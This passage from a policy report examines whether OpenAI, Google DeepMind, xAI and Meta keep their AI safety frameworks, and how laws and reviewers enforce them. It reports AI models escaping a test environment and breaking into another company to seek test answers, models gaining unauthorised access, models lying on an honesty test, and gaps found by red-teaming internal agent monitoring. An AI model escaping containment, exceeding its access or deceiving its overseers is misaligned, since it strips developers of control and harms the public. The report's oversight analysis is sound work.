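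Anthropic's case is roughly comparable. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and by then it had dropped its promise to pause. In August it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's clause may explain why the two companies responded differently, but the incidents also differed. Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment.

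OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason both to look careful and to launch its best model soon. With so many causes within a few weeks, we can conclude only that the framework shaped OpenAI's response to Astra and that the break-in probably made OpenAI apply it more strictly.

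### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI said its rewrite of the framework would cover training and deployment together. The company had reason to hurry because it had just found that it either could not or did not want to literally follow an instruction for Critical models in the existing framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement by early December 2026. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write a structured safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That rule would have applied to the run OpenAI restarted in August. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its protections from research through to release,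 but it too was an explanation of the company's approach, not a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, so a review was due by April 2026. The company may have held one and decided to change nothing. In May, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But by then it had already called the wording about GPT-5.3-Codex ambiguous, and it left that wording in place.

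It is unclear who now looks after the framework from day to day. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework's 2023 version required that team to run the evaluations, keep a scorecard of risks and send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The 2025 version no longer assigns those duties to a named team, so OpenAI could disband the team without breaking a promise.

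Meanwhile, OpenAI kept building on Astra, and by the end of September it had launched always-on agents that run on the model. Its framework still included the clause requiring it to halt until it has specified a Critical standard.

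## What do the records of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta show?

The disputes over Google DeepMind and xAI concern smaller promises than OpenAI's halt clause, a drastic promise that applied once. These smaller promises apply to nearly every release and cover matters such as when to test a model, when to report on it and what score it needs.

### Four versions of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times. The table shows two of its promises, on when to test a model and when to hold it back, from the first *Frontier Safety Framework* to the 2026 version.

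| Version | When Google would test a model | When it would hold a model back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | It aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | If safeguards weren't ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after an exceptional gain in ability | Its response "may involve" a hold |
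| 3.0, September 2025 | At the first external release of a new model, and again after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | No mention of a hold, but a model that has reached a threshold goes to outside users only after an internal body accepts the case for its safety |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, except that Google must also believe a later version's gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk | Much the same, with some lesser dangers added |

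Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, had the broadest escape clause of the four. In it, Google warned that its adoption of the whole set of protocols "may depend on" whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 (2025) dropped that warning seven months later, but it still lets Google consider rivals' weaker safeguards when judging how much risk a release would add.

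Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its thresholds in version 3.0 of its framework, but it removed the numbers from two of them. In version 2.0, a model reached the first threshold for AI research if it made AI progress much faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast. Version 3.0 has only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". One of the old thresholds for cyberattacks was a tenfold cut in the resources needed for a serious attack, and the new one is enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The new wording is closer to what people fear, since an attack that takes fewer resources need not do more damage, but it is harder for anyone outside Google to check.

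### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including safety test results. In Seoul it had promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain how outsiders were involved in them. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that even Meta published system cards.

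A spokesperson said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, explained that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

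Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety tests. The card promised a full technical report only once per model family, after general release. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document that found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he said the delay might mean that Google had not finished its tests before the release, or that it had decided to withhold results until every user had the model. He also worried that one report per family would leave out versions that Google later fine-tuned for work like coding, which can behave quite differently from the original.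 Google called the charge that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its reports, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release.

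Google's defence depends on the word "experimental". The pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no date for a report, so Google could say it was never late. But people read a safety report to decide whether to trust a model they can already use, and hundreds of millions could use this one. Google reinterpreted its promise when it did not treat a mass release as a full release. It then kept the promise late and took five months to explain the British institute's role.

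Google did not clearly breach its own framework. Version 2.0 required an internal review only before "general availability", and only for models that had reached a threshold, which Google said this one had not. Under that wording, Google could have released a dangerous model to the public as a preview before reviewing it. Version 3.0, published three weeks after the letter, required the review before any external deployment. Version 3.1 made an exception for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google therefore accepted much of the parliamentarians' definition of deployment for its reviews, but neither version requires it to publish a report by any particular date.

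Google's reporting improved anyway. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published the model card that same month, along with a separate report on the tests its framework requires. Google DeepMind (2025) also named three of the outside organisations that had tested Gemini 3.

### Did the new Deep Think need new tests?

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, which its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional setting for complex problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and the organisation behind the test verified the score. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the campaign group that also accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

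Those two scores exaggerate what the upgrade achieved, because 31.1% is the ordinary model's score, not that of the old Deep Think, which was already built to do better on hard problems. The gains were also uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version had a competitive programming rating of 3,455, against 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro, but scored only 81.5% against 81.0% on a test that combines images and text.

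Version 3.0 of Google's framework, then in force, promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published one. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations", which it said confirmed the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had corrected its first statement and now said that the performance gain did not technically trigger the framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share them.

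A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on this model since the upgrade, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which could describe a new model or a new version of the old one. Version 3.0 of the framework always required a risk assessment when a new model was first released, and required one for a new version after a material gain.

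The gain was material in the ordinary sense of the word. A few months earlier, when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, it had held back the Deep Think setting for further safety testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. It is hard to see why the first Deep Think needed separate tests if a much stronger one could rely on the ordinary model's tests.

Google's best defence is a phrase in brackets under which the steps of a risk assessment "do not need to be repeated" if the previous assessment is still appropriate. A model can become much better at puzzles without becoming better at helping someone make a weapon. But someone has to check whether this is true of a given model, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its own estimates of harm from such weapons as highly uncertain.

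The clause required an assessment but didn't require Google to publish it, so the missing report was not in itself a breach. Google reinterpreted the trigger by denying that a gain of this size met it. Outsiders can't tell whether Google still did what the clause requires, because they don't know when it ran the extra tests or whether those tests covered each of the framework's dangers. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that this gives companies an incentive to publish nothing, since they then avoid the scrutiny that more open companies receive.

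Two months later, Google changed the clause. Version 3.0 required a new assessment after a material gain because the gain might undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 turned that explanation into a second condition. If an upgrade doubled a model's scores in mathematics and programming, that was enough to require a further assessment under version 3.0. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes the gain could matter for one of the dangers the framework covers, and Google may run lighter versions of its tests to find out. The change saves work on harmless upgrades and makes Google's position on Deep Think much easier to defend if a similar case arises.

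Google's change log lists "more detail on our risk management process" but not the new condition. It also omits that Google now promises to review the framework every year, where it had promised to update it. Other changes in version 3.1 made the framework stricter. Google raised its security standard for models that reach a misuse threshold, to guard against insiders and well-funded criminals, and began to track some dangers at a lower level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the stronger security and described the rules for reassessing new versions as easier to understand than before.

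Version 3.1 was still the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July 2026. Google's claim in the 2026 Safety Index that it had fully implemented its framework is therefore not evidence of how it applied the old clause in February.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no restriction on anything the company was then building. xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, and finished the framework on 20 August. The promise to update was kept about three months late, and a major release fell within the delay.

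The finished version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a numerical limit for release, which Google's and Anthropic's frameworks did not. xAI would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, which LLM Stats' *MASK* describes as a set of 1,000 questions that measure whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie. For instance, a model might be told to promote a product and then asked about a fault it knows of.

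The limit was lenient, since a model could lie 499 times in 1,000 and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published within weeks, also argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with" the risk of an AI catastrophically working against people. If so, xAI could keep this promise and reduce the danger very little, an example of what Bromley and Powell called means-ends decoupling.

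xAI exceeded the limit within a week. The company's card for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, carries the date 26 August, six days after the framework. Gallagher reports that the model lied on 71.9% of the MASK questions, and that xAI considered the limit inapplicable because it had designed the model for coding. AI Lab Watch had noticed the problem first. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported in The Information that company documents showed a violation.

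xAI's reason has some merit. Programmers seldom press a coding tool to lie about the kinds of things MASK asks, so a bad score may reveal little about how the tool behaves at work. On the other hand, a coding model often works without much supervision and reports on what it has done. If it says that its program passed every test when the program failed, a programmer may install faulty software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) itself acknowledges that the model's ability to use tools creates risks of misuse beyond those of a chatbot. Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* page, written for business customers, warns that Microsoft's own evaluation found the model less safe than others it sells in the same way.

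xAI can't defend itself much on the wording either. The critique quotes the limit as "our risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", and the sentence makes no exception for coding models. The framework's introduction does refer to thresholds that the company "may utilize", but xAI would have had no reason to make the limit a condition for deployment if it were optional. If the reported score is correct, xAI breached its framework. It could have avoided this by limiting the clause to general-purpose models before the release, which would at least have shown readers how little the promise covered.

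A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, did meet the threshold. Gallagher writes that it had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. Since the threshold is a limit on lying, this must mean that the model lied 49% of the time, whereas an actual honesty rate of 49% could have meant a failure. LLM Stats lists a score of 51% for the model, which fits if the site counts the answers that were not lies.

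On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that scored 49% would have told about 490 lies, ten fewer than the limit. Chance alone typically shifts a result near one half by about 16 questions in either direction, so another set of similar questions could have put the same model over the limit. xAI kept its promise, because the promise was about the score. But the score is weak evidence that the model's real tendency to lie was below one half, and it doesn't show whether xAI trained the model to be more honest or tested several versions and chose one that passed.

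The number made it easier to check whether xAI had kept its commitment. Outsiders could disagree about whether Deep Think's gain was "material", but anyone could see that xAI's 71.9% was over its limit of 50%. xAI still released the model.

xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 31 December with one that, by its own account, complies with a new Californian law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports tests for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation "in accordance with" that text. In the next version, dated 30 June, xAI (2026) still lists a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours it evaluates. The card is xAI's own account, but it does show that the company now reports on the tests its framework calls for, which it did not do when it launched Grok 4.

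### Meta's promise to stop

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it makes a stronger promise than any in the later versions of Google's framework. In the passage METR quotes, Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

A model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta has described. In one of the scenarios behind them, small groups with low or moderate skills can reliably carry out complex laboratory work with dangerous organisms. If a new Meta model could guide such a group, but a rival had released an equally helpful model a month earlier, Meta could conclude that its own model does not uniquely enable anything, and continue. The promise to stop therefore grows weaker as other companies release more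 dangerous models. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

A reasonable argument for Meta's approach is that withholding a model protects nobody if the same help is available elsewhere. The argument is weaker if several companies use it at once, each pointing to the others' models.

Meta released Llama 4 two months after publishing the framework. Anyone can download the model's weights, so Meta could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had found a danger. Tests before release were therefore especially important, but Kahn and Nolan describe Llama 4's model card as similar in length and detail to Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised it for the same reason. Meta kept its promise to publish by reporting on the model promptly, though in little detail. The card is too short to show whether Meta tested Llama 4 properly against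 its own scenarios.

There is also no sign that Llama 4 came near the critical threshold, so its release doesn't show whether Meta would stop. According to the 2026 Safety Index, Meta has since weakened its promise to pause. Llama 4 should still be judged against the 2025 wording, but the weaker text applies to models Meta released after the change.

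## Do laws and outside reviewers make companies follow their frameworks?

No American law specifically required AI companies to follow their safety frameworks in August 2025, when xAI released a model that exceeded xAI's own limit on lying. California has required this since January 2026, New York will from January 2027, and Illinois will from January 2028. The European Union has its own rules. All four let companies decide most of what their frameworks contain.

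### What the laws demand

| Rules | Start | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty | How a company may change its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The state's Attorney General, with a new office that can write further rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
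| Illinois, SB 315 | Registration in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | The state's Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Log what changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days |

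*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using a model internally, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably satisfy the law with a framework that promised little more than to weigh the evidence before each release.

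SB 53's rules on reports are stricter. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available to outsiders for almost any purpose except developing or evaluating it. Under these rules, Google would have had trouble calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and publishing the model card 22 days later. The law would have helped less with Deep Think, because it requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company's own framework describes how the company decides that a model has changed that much.

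The possible fines shrank as lawmakers negotiated. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

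The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gives the state a power that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and ask companies to report or publish more. If companies write frameworks with little detail, the office could demand more without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to the unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but lets the company forbid copying documents or taking notes. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

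The auditor and the company are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the company still picks and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois requires none of the measures that made the Gujarat auditors more truthful. Few auditors may be qualified, too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that ordinary auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

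The European rules specify more of what a framework must contain. The AI Act sets the legal duties, and a company can sign a code of practice to show that it meets them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether it has followed the framework, list any lapses and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if it might lapse again. Anthropic voluntarily published such a list in 2024.

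A company that signs the code also has less freedom to weaken its promises. If it removes a safeguard that other leading companies use, its framework may no longer be state of the art, so the change could itself depart from the code. The three American laws contain no such limit.

The EU AI Office can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the office is meant to escalate its use of these powers, starting with requests for information. The powers only took effect on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how they affect what companies do.

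### Complaints, subpoenas and a lawsuit

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was an early test of SB 53. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to follow its own framework. If the framework's wording was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, letting a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

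SB 53 exempts false or misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but good faith doesn't excuse a company for failing to follow its framework. Even if OpenAI acted in good faith, a court would still have to decide what its framework required, and vaguer text makes that harder to prove.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, because anyone can check whether an assessment is missing. OpenAI could answer that Astra's system card already reports tests of misalignment and monitoring, and SB 53 lets a company put the required summaries in a system card.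 The question would then be whether those tests amount to the assessment OpenAI had promised.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to more official action. On 4 August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also said his team was looking very closely at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

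California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

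A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company's framework promised. SB 53's cap on fines doesn't limit such a claim, because the law leaves duties under other laws in place. SB 53 also may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the law, an escaped model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, does catastrophic harm, or deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company to look for test answers might do none of these.

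The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using an older law. In October 2026 it confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reports that the agency is relying on its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to its models.

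This power could cover promises that SB 53 doesn't. If a company tells customers that it won't release a model without a certain safeguard and then releases one without it, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, whatever kind of document it appeared in. But a subpoena is only a request for evidence, and neither the FTC's inquiry nor California's lawsuit yet shows whether enforcement makes companies follow their frameworks.

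### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework for legal purposes. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, although it had endorsed the law and already had the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. In her account, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It published its reasons, although SB 53 would not have required it to if the promise was only in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

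On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it needs for the EU code. The document's highest tier for hacking ability, Tier 3, has much the same definition as the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Only the Preparedness Framework contains the halt clause. In the legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and no tier has a list of required safeguards.

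If OpenAI had completely ignored the halt clause in August 2026 and trained a larger version of Astra without new controls, it would have breached the Preparedness Framework. But California would have found it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken the framework the company had named as its legal one.

The state would still have two arguments. SB 53 defines a framework as any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might cover a promise the company never meant to keep. OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly said which one.

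OpenAI says it keeps its legal text separate from the Preparedness Framework because the framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A good argument for this is that a company will write down fewer ambitious goals if the state can fine it for missing any of them. A separate legal text lets the company keep experimenting in the voluntary one. OpenAI's legal text is broader in one respect, since it covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI sets no tiers for this risk in the legal text and calls its approach exploratory.

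Gallagher sees the same arrangement at Anthropic as a way to minimise what the law can enforce. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. She prefers the model used in accounting, where companies don't write the standards their auditors apply. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes the opposing view. He thinks SB 53 is better for not prescribing methods, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the best ones.

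OpenAI may have had both motives. Either way, its only promise to halt development is now outside the document it wrote to comply with the law, and the Illinois auditors may never have to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise.

### Why a bigger fine may not be enough

Suppose a company has promised to have a filter against weapons questions working before it releases a model. The model is ready, but the filter needs another 30 days, and each day of delay costs $10 million. The company has four choices:

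- Comply and wait, which costs $300 million.
- Revise the promise before the release, which costs $10 million in criticism and lost customers.
- Reinterpret the promise, for example by calling the release a preview. This costs $5 million in criticism, plus a one-in-ten chance that the authorities treat it as a breach.
- Breach the promise openly, which costs $40 million in lost business plus the fine.

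The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, under four sets of rules.

| Choice | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $500 million | Fine of $500 million, and changes to a framework take effect after 45 days | Same fine and delay, and an outside body rejects eight in ten doubtful readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Revise | 10 | 10 | 460 | 460 |
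| Reinterpret | 9 | 59 | 59 | 437 |
| Breach | 41 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Cheapest | Reinterpret | Revise | Reinterpret | Comply |

If the fine is five hundred times larger, the company revises its promise instead of reinterpreting it, but it still releases the model without the filter. The larger fine only gives it more reason to change the text in time. If a change can't take effect for 45 days, revising becomes less attractive, and the company goes back to reinterpreting. It waits for the filter only when, in addition to this delay, someone else is likely to reject a convenient interpretation.

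The figures are invented, based on the assumptions that the authorities always catch an open breach and that the company cares only about money. Companies sometimes accept setbacks that no law imposes, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. Even so, the second column resembles what would happen if California raised its fines and changed nothing else. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time and gives it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so the public may learn of a weaker promise only after the model is released.

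California's actual maximum fine for one violation is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the fine equals less than eight minutes of revenue. Delaying one model wouldn't stop Anthropic's other sales, but if it reduced daily revenue by even 1%, Anthropic would lose more than the fine on the first day.

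The European maximum fine is much larger than California's. For a large company, it is 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days of revenue, which would be roughly $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. A fine of that size could outweigh the benefit of releasing a model a few weeks early. California could count several violations in one episode, since SB 53 sets its maximum per violation and doesn't specify how to count them, but it would need about two thousand violations to reach $2 billion.

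### What a listed company owes its investors

Investors in a publicly traded company can also sue under American securities law if it misled them about something important to the value of their shares, and their claims grow with their losses. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If investors discovered that the company had lied about its safeguards and the share price fell by 1%, they would lose about $17.5 billion. They would have to prove their case and could recover only part of that loss, but even a small part would be far more than any state fine.

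This gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its safety record accurately, as it evidently tried to do when it announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research, but much less reason to keep a particular promise. A company can protect itself by warning investors that it may change its framework or fail to follow it. If it then releases a model with a weaker safeguard and discloses this, it hasn't misled anyone. Also, securities law protects shareholders, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm aren't shareholders.

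### What outside reviewers could see

The laws and lawsuits all depend on someone finding out what a company did. METR has had more inside access to two of the companies than most outsiders. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

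METR saw material that Anthropic withheld from the public, including examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and would have had no way to know this.

But METR could not verify that the models were safe. It called Anthropic's Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had kept its promise to publish the report, but the review shows that a company can keep such a promise and still provide little assurance of safety. The argument that limited abilities keep the risk low also gets weaker with each more capable model.

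In METR's other project, one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

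The testers could try the system instead of reading about it, so their result was more concrete than a scorecard could have been. It covered one part of OpenAI's protections as of 21 July. The testers couldn't tell whether the later changes closed every gap, and they weren't checking whether OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework as a whole. Both projects also depended on the company's cooperation.

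An evaluator who worked permanently inside a company could see much more of what happens between reports. They might have known, for example, the unpublished date that would settle whether Anthropic briefly breached its old security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4. They could also notice if staff shortened a test that other teams relied on.

In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal on such evaluators by 15 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Government evaluators would depend less on a company's goodwill than evaluators the company invites. But neither kind could tell whether a model is safe without a test that can detect the danger. Evaluators who spend years among the same colleagues may also come to share their view of what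 is acceptable.

Anthropic's management can't simply choose friendly reviewers for its Risk Reports, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over outside reviews. Anthropic says it has also been required to brief the Trust regularly since April 2026. But the Trust gets most of its information from the managers it is supposed to check, and reviewers may miss a lapse that a Risk Report leaves out.

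### What staff can report

Employees are often the only people who know that a company skipped a test or released a model early. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its directors and officers, except that a director or officer accused in a report does not receive that report.

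SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The protection is for reports of SB 53 violations, so an employee who reports a broken promise that appears only in a company's voluntary framework may not have it unless the lapse also creates a specific and substantial danger.

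Anthropic's own policy helps fill the second gap. It lets staff report suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy and forbids retaliation against them. In a March 2026 update, Anthropic added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could be useful when the policy's wording is vague, because an employee may notice that a test seems inadequate without being sure that it breaks a rule.

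Staff can reveal a lapse that no outsider would think to look for, but their reports are evidence of a violation, not proof. If nobody reports anything, the company may be following its framework, or its staff may be afraid to speak. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports to the state. The summary will combine the reports and remove names, so readers may learn that staff have raised concerns but not at which company.

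## Which features of a written commitment go with its being kept?

Lawmakers have left companies to write most of their frameworks themselves, so how firmly a framework binds a company depends largely on its wording. In other industries, promises with features such as low cost and outside monitoring were kept more often. Comparing promises from the company cases shows whether the same is true of frontier AI companies.

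### Sixteen promises in one table

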